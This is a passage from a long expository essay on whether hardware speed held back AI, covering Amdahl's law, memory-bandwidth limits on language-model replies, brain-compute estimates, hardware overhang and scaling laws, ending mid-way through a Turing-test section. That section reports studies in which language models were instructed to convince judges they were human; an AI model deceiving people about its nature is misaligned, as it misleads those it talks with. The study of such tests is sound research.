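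Some of a program's work may be serial, meaning that its steps must be done one after another. If a program took a week to reply on one processor and one second of that work was serial, about 604,800 processors could do the rest in one more second. If the serial part took a minute, no number of processors could produce a reply in less than a minute. If it took an hour, the program could run at most 168 times faster.

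Faster processors also run the serial part of a program faster, but much of a modern chip's performance comes from doing many operations at once. A strictly serial program would therefore get only a small part of the 200-fold gain between the P100 and the GB300, and almost nothing from the growing number of chips in a supercomputer.

Real programs often do worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because processors that share a job also have to exchange results. Feng and colleagues measured this by running the same simulation on increasing numbers of LineShine's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. With half of their brain model, four times as many nodes made the simulation about 3.7 times faster. Eight times as many made it only about 5.7 times faster, because each node by then had too little computing to keep it busy while messages were in transit. When they enlarged the model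 as they added nodes, computation time stayed close to 2,900 seconds from 144 nodes to 18,432. Enlarging both lets researchers simulate a bigger brain in about the same time, but it doesn't make any one brain run faster.

A good reply may not require a long serial computation, since nerve cells are slow and a brain converses by having billions of them work at once. Lu and colleagues advance their simulation in steps of one millisecond, so a ten-second reply would take 10,000 steps in sequence, each with a huge amount of work to share among processors. A message between neighbouring nodes on LineShine takes about a microsecond, a thousandth of a step. If a simulation with this structure took a week on one processor, many processors could in principle remove most of the delay. But the slow machine might instead spend the week revising a single draft millions of times, with each revision depending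 on the last. Extra processors would then help only within each revision.

### A language model that takes eight days

Language models, the programs behind present chatbots, write a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token depends on those before it, but many processors can share the work of producing it. For each token, the computer has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training. When the model serves one user and uses all its weights for every token, the shortest possible time per token is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which the computer can read them.

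A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). If the weights sit on a disk that delivers 0.1 GB per second, reading them all for each token takes 700 seconds, and a 1,000-token reply takes about eight days. An ordinary processor reads about 50 GB per second from main memory, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a work on running language models without special chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, reads about 3,350 GB per second.

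| Where the computer reads the weights from | GB per second | Time per token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow disk | 0.1 | 700 seconds | 8.1 days |
| Main memory of an ordinary computer | 50 | 1.4 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Memory of an H100 | 3,350 | 0.021 seconds | 21 seconds |

The program and its replies are the same in all three cases. The H100 is 33,500 times faster than the disk, a difference of 15 doublings. The owner of the disk can buy the faster memory now, whereas a gain that large would take 60 years at the trend for memory bandwidth, which is one doubling every four years. A program can take a week per reply simply because its owner has the wrong equipment.

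Faster arithmetic would hardly help here. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10^14 for the whole reply. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* puts an ordinary processor's speed at about 10^12 operations per second, so the arithmetic would take 140 seconds. Reading the weights takes 1,400 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

To produce the reply in two seconds, the computer would have to read 35,000 GB per second, about as much as ten or eleven H100s can read together. Several chips can share the work because each can hold part of the weights, but they still have to produce the tokens one after another and exchange results before each token is complete.

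The 21 seconds is also a best case. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving a single user. An H100 achieved only 27 per cent of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower chip, achieved about 81 per cent. The paper attributes the H100's low figure to the time the computer's main processor takes to start each of the many small jobs on the chip. If the 70 GB model also achieved only 27 per cent, its reply would take 78 seconds. The loss would probably be smaller, because the chip would spend longer reading for each job.

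Replies also take longer as a conversation grows. The model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and it reads the whole cache again for each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, calculates that the cache for Meta's Llama 2 70B takes up 1.3 GB after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after about 128,000, which is longer than that model can handle. In our example, the larger cache would raise the time for 1,000 tokens from 21 seconds to about 34. Because the cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, the total time spent reading it grows roughly with the square of that length. This is much slower growth than that of Block's table, whose size multiplies with every exchange.

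### What limits generation now

The main limits on reply speed for one user are now memory bandwidth and the delay in passing messages between chips. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that this delay matters more than how much data the connections can carry. *LIMINAL* (2025), a theoretical study of the limits, estimates that a model with 405 billion weights can produce at most about 750 tokens per second for each user on systems with the fastest memory then in use. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take 1.3 seconds. Four times the bandwidth would make replies only about three times faster, because the messages would take just as long.

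Companies that serve many users often give each of them a slower reply than the hardware allows. A chip can use each weight it reads for many users' tokens before reading the next, which is called batching. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights on an A100, the H100's predecessor. Memory bandwidth limits a single user to about 145 tokens per second, but the chip could do the arithmetic for roughly 10,000. Batching uses this spare capacity, which greatly raises total throughput but doesn't speed up any user's reply and usually slows it. Services aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, so a 1,000-token reply takes 50 to 100 seconds. Users mind this less than waiting at a blank screen because they can start reading before the reply is complete.

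Engineers can shorten the wait by reducing the number of bytes the chip reads for each token. Patel and Singh describe methods that store each weight in three or four bits instead of sixteen, with little loss of accuracy. Going from sixteen bits to four allows up to four times as many tokens per second from the same memory. Other designs use only some of the weights for each token. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion at a time, although all 46.7 billion must stay in memory. Newer ways of storing the key-value cache have made it about ten times smaller.

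Another approach is to keep the weights closer to the circuits that use them. Cerebras and Groq make chips that hold weights in memory on the chip, which is much faster than separate memory but holds much less. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the limits of generation speed, cites a test in which a model with 70 billion weights produced 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. That speed is about a million times faster than in our example with the disk, and it produces 1,000 tokens in two-thirds of a second.

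The essay suggests going further by building the weights permanently into a chip's circuits, or by running ten small, fast models at once and having another model choose the best result. Under Amdahl's law, extra processors can't speed up the serial work of a large model, but the second idea may let them run several smaller models, with less serial work, that do as well as the large one. The essay's guess is that all such improvements together could cut the time for writing a program from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. Nobody has combined them, and some may interfere with each other.

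A user's wait depends on how many tokens the model generates before it answers, as well as on its speed per token. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before replying, so they generate many tokens before the user sees a word. At 1,500 tokens per second, a model that took a week to reply would have generated about 900 million tokens in sequence. Its owner would already have some of the fastest hardware available, and would do better to look for a way to reach the same answer in fewer tokens.

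## The argument that slow intelligent programs should already have existed

If AI had lacked only speed, someone should have been able to write an intelligent program that ran too slowly to be useful. Nobody is known to have done so, which suggests that something else was missing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a program that takes a week to reply is very hard to develop, and by some estimates the computers that AI researchers used before 1990 would have needed decades for each reply.

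### The argument

1. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough memory and time.
2. If speed were the only thing missing, someone could therefore have written a program that conversed like a person but took days or weeks over each reply.
3. Other people would have noticed such a program.
4. Nobody has noticed one.
5. Something besides speed was therefore missing.

Turing's account of universal computers supports the first step, although the condition about memory matters. It is much less obvious that someone could have written the program. The conclusion is also modest, because it doesn't rule out that hardware was missing too, or that better hardware would have helped people find whatever else they lacked.

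### Researchers who blamed software

John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop at which AI received its name, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of the late 1970s were already fast enough to be intelligent, "if only we knew how to program them". He thought programs had plenty of speed and memory, but only the mental abilities their designers understood well enough to build in. Some programs could do things that children learn only as teenagers, yet lacked abilities that two-year-olds have.

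He also thought that if a computer needs a huge amount of computation to match a person at some task, its programmers do not yet understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He expected that a better understanding of chess would lead to equally strong programs that did far less computation. On this view, the slow machine would be possible, but its author would have missed a better method. McCarthy's claim therefore goes beyond the argument above, because the absence of slow intelligent programs could show that software was missing, but not that a computer from 1977 was fast enough to run the right software at a useful speed.

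In a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether human-level AI would come from another thousandfold increase in speed, bigger neural networks, or more facts for Cyc, a large hand-written database of common-sense knowledge. By human-level AI he meant programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. He answered no to all three, and said that human-level AI might take five years or 500. Bigger neural networks have since achieved far more than his answer suggests, though they needed new methods as well as size.

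In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, the database researcher Jim Gray (1999) estimated that the brain performs about 100 trillion operations a second, thirty times more than the largest computers of the day, and stores at most 100 terabytes. He joked that supercomputers should start to show intelligence any day. Since they showed no sign of it, he concluded that "we are missing something *very* fundamental", and he did not think the existing software was on course to pass the Turing test within ten years. But he expected a machine to pass within fifty, because computers were approaching the power of simple brains.

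Gray reckoned that a desktop computer should be about as intelligent as a spider or a frog. This comparison avoids a weakness of the argument about slow programs, because a desktop could imitate a spider at full speed and nobody would have to wait a week to see whether it worked. Yet the programs he knew did not learn new things, as even a spider seems to. The comparison depends on the estimate of a spider's computing power, but it suggests that software was missing.

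The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, was less certain. He considered four reasons why computer models of minds and living things worked less well than the originals. Researchers might have set a few parameters wrongly, built models that were too simple, lacked computing power, or missed something nobody had yet imagined. He thought wrong parameters unlikely, because someone would have stumbled on the right ones by then. This reasoning resembles the argument about slow programs, but he did not use it to rule out a lack of computing power. He gave most attention to the possibility of a missing idea. He suggested that scientists who had never heard of computation would have to reinvent the idea before they could explain a computer they had found.

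As an example of a wrong parameter, Brooks suggested that neural networks might need five layers of artificial neurons instead of the usual three. Much deeper networks later turned out to work far better, and today's language models have dozens of layers. Researchers had not discovered this by 2001 partly because deep networks were slow and difficult to train. A simple change can therefore go undiscovered for years if it is slow and difficult to test.

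The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in his book *Human Compatible*, quoted by The Next Web, that "speed alone won't give us AI." He told Aventine in an interview that, crudely speaking, a faster machine just gets the wrong answer faster. He credited recent progress partly to hardware, but argued that people could use the extra computing power only because they had developed new algorithms. His remark about wrong answers applies to the programs people had, whereas the slow machine gives good answers. He means that nobody had a program that needed only to run faster.

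Kevin Korb, another computer scientist, thinks forecasts based on faster hardware fail because software writing and testing have improved much more slowly. He guesses that it would take 500 years to complete a model of the human brain, with its 10^14 or so synapses, because the software project would be many orders of magnitude larger than any yet attempted. But this treats the synapses as if programmers had to write them all, when a learning program can set the values for the synapses itself, as Turing hoped his child machine would.

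### How slow the program would have been

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI researchers had lacked computing power all along. He estimated the brain's power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
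2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach his estimate of the brain's speed before 2030. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation for its size as the retina. He checked it against Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency, so the comparison does little to support his estimate.

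The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) took Moravec's figure as a lower estimate. For a higher one, he multiplied 10^11 nerve cells by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations a second. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He concluded that AI could not possibly have succeeded in the 1970s and 1980s, because the hardware was too weak.

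The table applies both estimates to a reply that takes a person ten seconds, and counts one instruction as one operation. The computer speeds come from Moravec and Bostrom.

| Computer | Operations per second | Reply time if a brain does 10^14 | Reply time if a brain does 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI research computer, 1960–1990 | 10^6 | 32 years | 32,000 years |
| Typical AI research computer, 1998 | 5 × 10^8 | 23 days | 63 years |
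| Fastest supercomputer, December 1997 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 11 minutes | 7.7 days |

If either estimate is roughly right, the absence of a slow intelligent program before 1990 is weak evidence about software. A researcher in 1977 who had a perfect program would have waited 32 years for its first reply. On the lower estimate, a typical AI research computer could not have produced a reply within a week until about 2000, when it would have reached about 1,650 MIPS. On the higher estimate, even the fastest computer in the world in 1997 would have replied too slowly to be practical.

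The supercomputer figures are harder for Moravec to explain, because an 11-minute wait would not have stopped anyone from recognising intelligent replies. He answered that nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, and that scientists needed such machines for physics. The expense would be much greater under the higher estimate. Bostrom mentions a $94 million computer, ordered by the US government, that would perform 3 trillion operations a second. It would need nearly four days for a ten-second reply. If it lasted four years, each reply would account for about $250,000 of its price.

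Computers were also short of memory. Moravec observed that they have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and he estimated that the brain has roughly the same ratio, with 100 million megabytes of storage. On these figures, a computer that is 100 million times too slow also has about 100 million times too little memory, so it could not hold the program, however long its owner was willing to wait for an answer.

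These calculations assume that a program must do about as much work as a brain. A cleverer method might need much less, as McCarthy believed. In an essay for the online science magazine Edge, Moravec accepted that a highly abstract program might achieve humanlike intelligence on existing computers. He also thought that even the most efficient program might need far more power than a personal computer had, and that writing it might be "superhumanly difficult". Brain estimates can therefore show that a slow program need not have existed without proving that hardware was the only obstacle.

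The evidence from simpler animals is also disputed. Bostrom wrote that the computers of the 1970s had about as much power as insects and about as much intelligence. Gray thought that much faster computers still did not learn like a spider, but neither proposed a test that would settle the matter.

Later supercomputers offer a better check. They passed 10^14 operations a second in about 2005, within Bostrom's range, and no program that conversed like a person appeared then or for many years afterwards. Bostrom had warned that AI researchers might wait another decade for access to such machines, so not all of the delay is evidence of missing software. But his case for hardware also depended on researchers learning more about how the brain works, which he guessed would take fifteen years.

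### Whether anyone could have developed it

A program that takes a week to reply gives its author only 52 replies a year to learn from. Suppose it has 1,000 faults, and each becomes visible in a finished reply only after the author has corrected the previous one. The author would spend less than three hours waiting if each reply took ten seconds, but 19 years if each took a week. Extra computers could try several corrections at once, but the author would still have to correct each fault before finding the next.

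This makes it much less likely that anyone would have written the slow machine. But the number of faults is invented, and a sensible author would not wait for complete replies. They could test parts of the program separately, give it easier conversations, or stop it once the first few words were wrong. Programmers have developed other slow programs this way.

In computer vision, slow programs did come before fast ones. Moravec describes programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to find objects in a jumbled bin, a job that would take less than four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. According to Brooks, one program in the late 1970s needed ten minutes to find the edges in a single image. By 2001, vision systems were tracking several moving objects at thirty images a second, processing images 18,000 times as fast. That is about 14 doublings, or 21 years at 18 months each, which roughly matches the time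 that had passed. The newer systems did a different job, so the match may be a coincidence.

Researchers also had limited patience for slow programs. Moravec says the evidence from vision programs stops at this point because "research careers are too short", and computer memories too small, for much more elaborate experiments. The bin-picking programs ran about a thousand times too slowly to be practical, while the slow machine is 60,000 times slower than one that answers in ten seconds.

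A much longer run can be worthwhile if a single answer is enough. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The same run would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS computer, but it could still have been worthwhile because mathematicians could check the proof and needed only one. A single good reply would be much weaker evidence that a program could hold a conversation.

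People write programs for the machines they have. Moravec says that general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell and the number of research groups rose, so researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000. He says they put up with such weak computers partly out of habit and partly because they still believed the early machines should have been powerful enough. If so, that belief discouraged the experiments that could have shown it was wrong.

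Optical character recognition, in which a program reads printed text, shows how slow hardware could hinder a program's development more than its use. Moravec reports that at 10 MIPS, good programs used hand-made detectors for the parts of letters and did very little learning. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. A finished program of that kind could have run on a 1-MIPS computer a hundred times more slowly, which might have been tolerable for a short document, but developing it there would have been much harder. Moravec says that text and speech programs took months or years to train. If three months of that was computation, the same training would have taken 25 years at 1 MIPS.

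An old computer can therefore be able to run a program that would have been almost impossible to create on it. Learning methods and the supply of examples also improved in those years, so faster hardware may not be the only reason the new programs became possible. But the absence of a slow early version does not show that only ideas were missing.

Kalai suggests that an efficient program might exist but be infeasible to find. Intelligent programs could then be missing even if every computer was fast enough to run one. Evolution gives some reason to doubt that the search is infeasible, because it produced human brains in limited time and with a limited number of organisms. Unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, finding something that converses does not require more resources than a planet has, though it might still have required more than any laboratory had in the twentieth century.

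If someone had written a slow intelligent program, people would probably have noticed it, provided they let it finish. EQP's proof impressed mathematicians, and a program that wrote good letters would surely have attracted at least as much interest. But after six days, a program that needs a week looks the same as one that will never answer, so a researcher who shared a computer with others might well have stopped it on the first afternoon.

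### Whether chess and Go programs were superhuman but slow

Chess seems to provide an example of a slow program that nobody recognised at the time. Brooks says that the essential ideas of Deep Blue were already in MacHack, a program he dates to 1965, which could consider only a few thousand moves a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. At 3,000 a second, MacHack would have taken more than four months to consider as many moves as Deep Blue did in three minutes. A game of forty such turns would have taken it about 15 years, so nobody would have organised one.

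MacHack would probably not have beaten Kasparov even then, because speed was the largest thing it lacked but not the only one. Moravec attributes the progress of chess programs to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore, and also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Grandmasters had also helped Deep Blue's team tune its scoring.

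In an online argument, the writer Gwern Branwen could think of no AI that had surpassed people at a task while still being slower. The AI researcher Ege Erdil answered that chess programs had done so. He said that in 1997 a program on an ordinary computer had a rating of about 2400 to 2500, but could have played as well as the best people if given orders of magnitude more time. He thought examples seemed rare only because nobody says a machine can do a task until it does it at a reasonable speed.

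The available figures roughly support Erdil. According to Moravec, Kasparov's rating had passed 2800 that year, so the usual formula predicts that he would score between 85 and 91 per cent against a program rated 2400 to 2500. Moravec also says that examining one position took about 16,000 instructions on average, so a 100-MIPS personal computer could examine some 6,000 positions a second. It would have needed about two months to examine as many as Deep Blue did in three minutes. Deep Blue won its six-game match in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws, which is good evidence that it had reached Kasparov's level but only weak evidence that it was better than him.

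Gwern's main objection was that extra time had historically helped people more than machines. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and can analyse the most promising lines very deeply, and Gwern believed that they still beat programs. He also noted that a personal computer of the period might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and that extra time would be of little use once this was full. A chess search can continue with little memory, but it then repeats work on positions that are no longer stored. Two months per move may therefore be too optimistic.

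Another participant noted that Erdil had meant giving the program more time while leaving the human with the usual amount. Gwern had already set this case aside as trivial, because in that sense superhuman chess had existed since someone first wrote down a procedure for searching every line of play, and the other participant agreed. Newman's 1952 chess routine was such a procedure. Gwern added that writing one down had not been trivial, since Edgar Allan Poe had once argued that no machine could play chess even in principle.

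The slow machine fits Erdil's description because it takes a week to match what a person says immediately. Chess shows that a program can reach human quality before it reaches human speed. It also shows why people might ignore such a program. For decades, chess programs seemed weak next to strong human players, although much of the difference was that the programs needed longer to find good moves.

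Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess, supports the other side. Brooks predicted that even a computer with the processing power of a brain would not play Go well by brute-force search alone. McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought they needed to divide a position into parts, analyse each one, and then work out how the parts affected one another. Erdil argued that the Go programs of the time, which were only as good as strong amateurs, could also have been superhuman with enough time, and with much less of it than an exhaustive search would need, but nobody ran them for long enough to find out. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, was faster than earlier programs and also used a different method, in which neural networks judged positions and chose which moves to examine.

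Conversation is harder still in one respect, because the rules of chess and Go define perfect play, but nobody knew how to write a comparable rule for recognising a good reply. That specific gap is a better reason to think that software was missing than the mere absence of a slow program.

### Whether hardware or software arrives last

If programmers find the right software before computers can run it quickly, intelligent machines should arrive gradually. The slow machine is an extreme example. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, the machine would still take about 20 minutes to reply after thirteen and a half years, so people would have a long time to prepare.

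*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what happens if the software comes last. It begins with a common argument for human-level AI before 2060, which assumes that computers will soon exceed the brain's processing power and that suitable software will probably follow within two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their talk, reports that critics usually attack the software assumption. Sandberg agrees that better hardware has only weakly improved AI in many fields. Progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers can plan only after seeing earlier results. He says that ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten.

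Sandberg then considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so even faster. If sufficient hardware arrives after the software, the first human-level AI will need almost the largest computer its makers can afford. That will leave little computing power for more copies, so the explosion can grow only about as fast as hardware does. If the software arrives last, computers will already be much faster than the program needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. The program's owners can then immediately run many copies or a faster version. If hardware had been sufficient for twenty years and had doubled in power every 18 months since, the money that first bought enough computing power for one copy would now buy enough for about 10,000. He concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for an intelligence explosion that is both late and smooth.

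This argument treats hardware and software as more separate than they are. Faster computers also shorten experiments, so a shortage of hardware may have caused part of the delay that Sandberg attributes to software. An overhang also requires that researchers cannot make good use of the surplus hardware before the software succeeds. If each improvement in software lets them use more computers, they will produce a series of increasingly capable programs instead of one abrupt success.

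Copies of an AI that worked as researchers might also run short of computing power for their own experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this objection with a formula from economics. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the amount of research labour, each as a multiple of its present level. With equal weight on both, the pace of software progress is

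(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither can replace the other completely. Suppose that ρ is −0.2, K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. The term with L shrinks to zero, which leaves (½)^(−5), or 32. This agrees with the limit of about thirty times the present pace that Forethought gives for an unlimited supply of AI researchers. A limit of that size would stop an explosion from accelerating for ever, but people would still see a year's progress in about twelve days. The result also depends heavily on ρ. At −1, the limit would be only twice the present pace.

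The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects more generally, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the case for an explosion rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support. An online digest of his paper, *Summary*, notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go and other fields. By Moravec's account, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 to over 2700 while the number of sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 80 points per doubling, even if all of the gain came from hardware. But a chess rating is not a simple measure of intelligence, and whether the gains look small depends on the scale. Every 80 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.6, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

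There is also reason to expect many copies even if hardware is the last requirement to be met. Moravec predicted that large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the training, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many robots. After training, a computer of that size could run 1,000 of the finished programs. Sandberg's claim that little computing power would be left for copies holds only if running the first human-level AI takes about as much hardware as creating it.

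## How more hardware helped to produce conversational machines

Some language models can now pass for people in short typed conversations, and they replied within seconds as soon as they were trained. More hardware helped mainly by making it possible to train them. This worked only because researchers had found methods that turn extra computation into better conversation.

### Learning to predict text

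A language model begins as a network of random weights. Training on text then goes as follows.

1. The network reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next.
2. The computer calculates the loss, a measure of error. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one in eight, the loss is about 2.08. If it was 1, the loss is zero.
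3. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

The network learns the rules of grammar and conversation without being given them, because they help it predict text. For the same reason, it learns that Paris is in France and that someone who has just been insulted may answer coldly. A network trained only to predict text continues documents rather than holding conversations, so developers train it further on sample dialogues and people's ratings of its replies. For the early chatbots, this second stage used a small fraction of the training computation.

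Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that working out the adjustments adds about four operations per weight to the two that a network needs to predict a token. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes a total computation C of about

C = 6ND

Processors can share most of the work of training a language model if the network's design allows it. The recurrent networks that researchers used for language until about 2017 read a passage one token at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can process every position in a training passage at once, because the whole passage is available from the start. It has to go token by token only when it writes something new. Training transformers therefore suited chips that were improving mainly by doing more operations at the same time.

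### What extra training compute achieves

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the computation well between model size and data, the loss L followed a power law:

L = (k/C)^0.05

where k is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Ten times the training compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A ten per cent reduction takes about eight times the compute, and halving the loss would take 2^20 times as much, or about a million. If only model size is in short supply, doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 0.95.

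Each equal proportional reduction in loss multiplies the cost by the same factor, so cost grows exponentially with the number of such reductions. Extra hardware was still worth buying because small reductions in loss came with large improvements in what the models could do. The trend was also regular, holding over more than six orders of magnitude, so a company could train some small models, extend the trend and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

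Amdahl's law limits how much more hardware can speed up training, because each adjustment of the weights has to wait for the one before. But Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of adjustments grows only as C^0.03, where C is the compute used for training, so a billion times more compute would require less than twice as many adjustments. The rest of the added compute goes into larger models and into processing more text before each adjustment, and many chips can share that work. Later research recommended more training text than Kaplan and colleagues had, and so probably more adjustments, but most of the extra work could still run in parallel.

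### Larger models or more text

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that ten times the compute should be used to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and reached a different answer from Kaplan and colleagues. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times larger. They gave two main reasons for the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to a model during training, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Many of the models in that earlier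 study were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a graph and fitted the formula again:

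L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and they rounded the results too heavily. Their constants implied about 70 training tokens per weight, although their other two methods suggested about 20. The new constants also give about 20, so the correction removed a contradiction within the paper without changing its main recommendation.

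Two models from the laboratory DeepMind show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model | Extra loss from too few weights | Extra loss from too little text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
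| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss a little, but the extra text lowers it by more. The predicted difference of 0.026 is small, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read individual losses from the graph only to within about 0.01. Chinchilla also did better in practice, correctly answering 67.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

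Chinchilla also needs only a quarter as much computation for each token of a reply. Twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a developer who expects millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on even more text. This takes more computation during training but less for every later reply, which usually makes replies faster, so hardware used for training can also reduce latency.

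### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use computation eventually prove most effective. He described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off. A breakthrough later comes from a simpler approach that relies on search or learning and improves as computers get cheaper.

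Sutton's first example is chess, where deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton thought researchers kept relying too much on human knowledge because they planned as if their computing power would stay the same, when far more becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

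Brooks, who had wondered in 2001 whether AI was missing an idea, replied the same month in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed the networks that succeeded in vision. They had built human knowledge about images into convolutional networks, which apply the same detectors all over an image and so don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People also had to collect and label the training pictures. He thought people were still using their ingenuity, but on a different part of the work.

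The same reply applies to language. Sutton was giving advice about which methods to look for, and the transformer is a good example of the kind he recommended, since it contains few rules about language. Somebody still had to invent it, and a computer that searched through arbitrary programs, as AIXItl does, would not have found it in any reasonable time, but Sutton did not claim that computation works without a method.

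Kaplan and colleagues' results support both men to some extent. With the number of weights fixed, changing the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss by only a few per cent. Much of the detailed design work that researchers might have done therefore made little difference. But all the networks in that comparison were already transformers, so it doesn't show how hard the basic design was to find. McCarthy's answer that bigger neural networks would not produce human-level AI was reasonable for the networks he knew, which were much less able to use extra computation.

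### Turing tests with language models

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first experiments in which a program passed a three-party version of the test, where a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. Earlier work, such as *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had used a two-party version, which is easier for the machine because the judge has to compare it with a remembered idea of how people talk rather than with a real person.

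The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with the human witness and a machine for at most five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

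The judges faced OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. All the language models received instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and details of the game. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

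*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a replication with 205 new participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each. The replication used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human.

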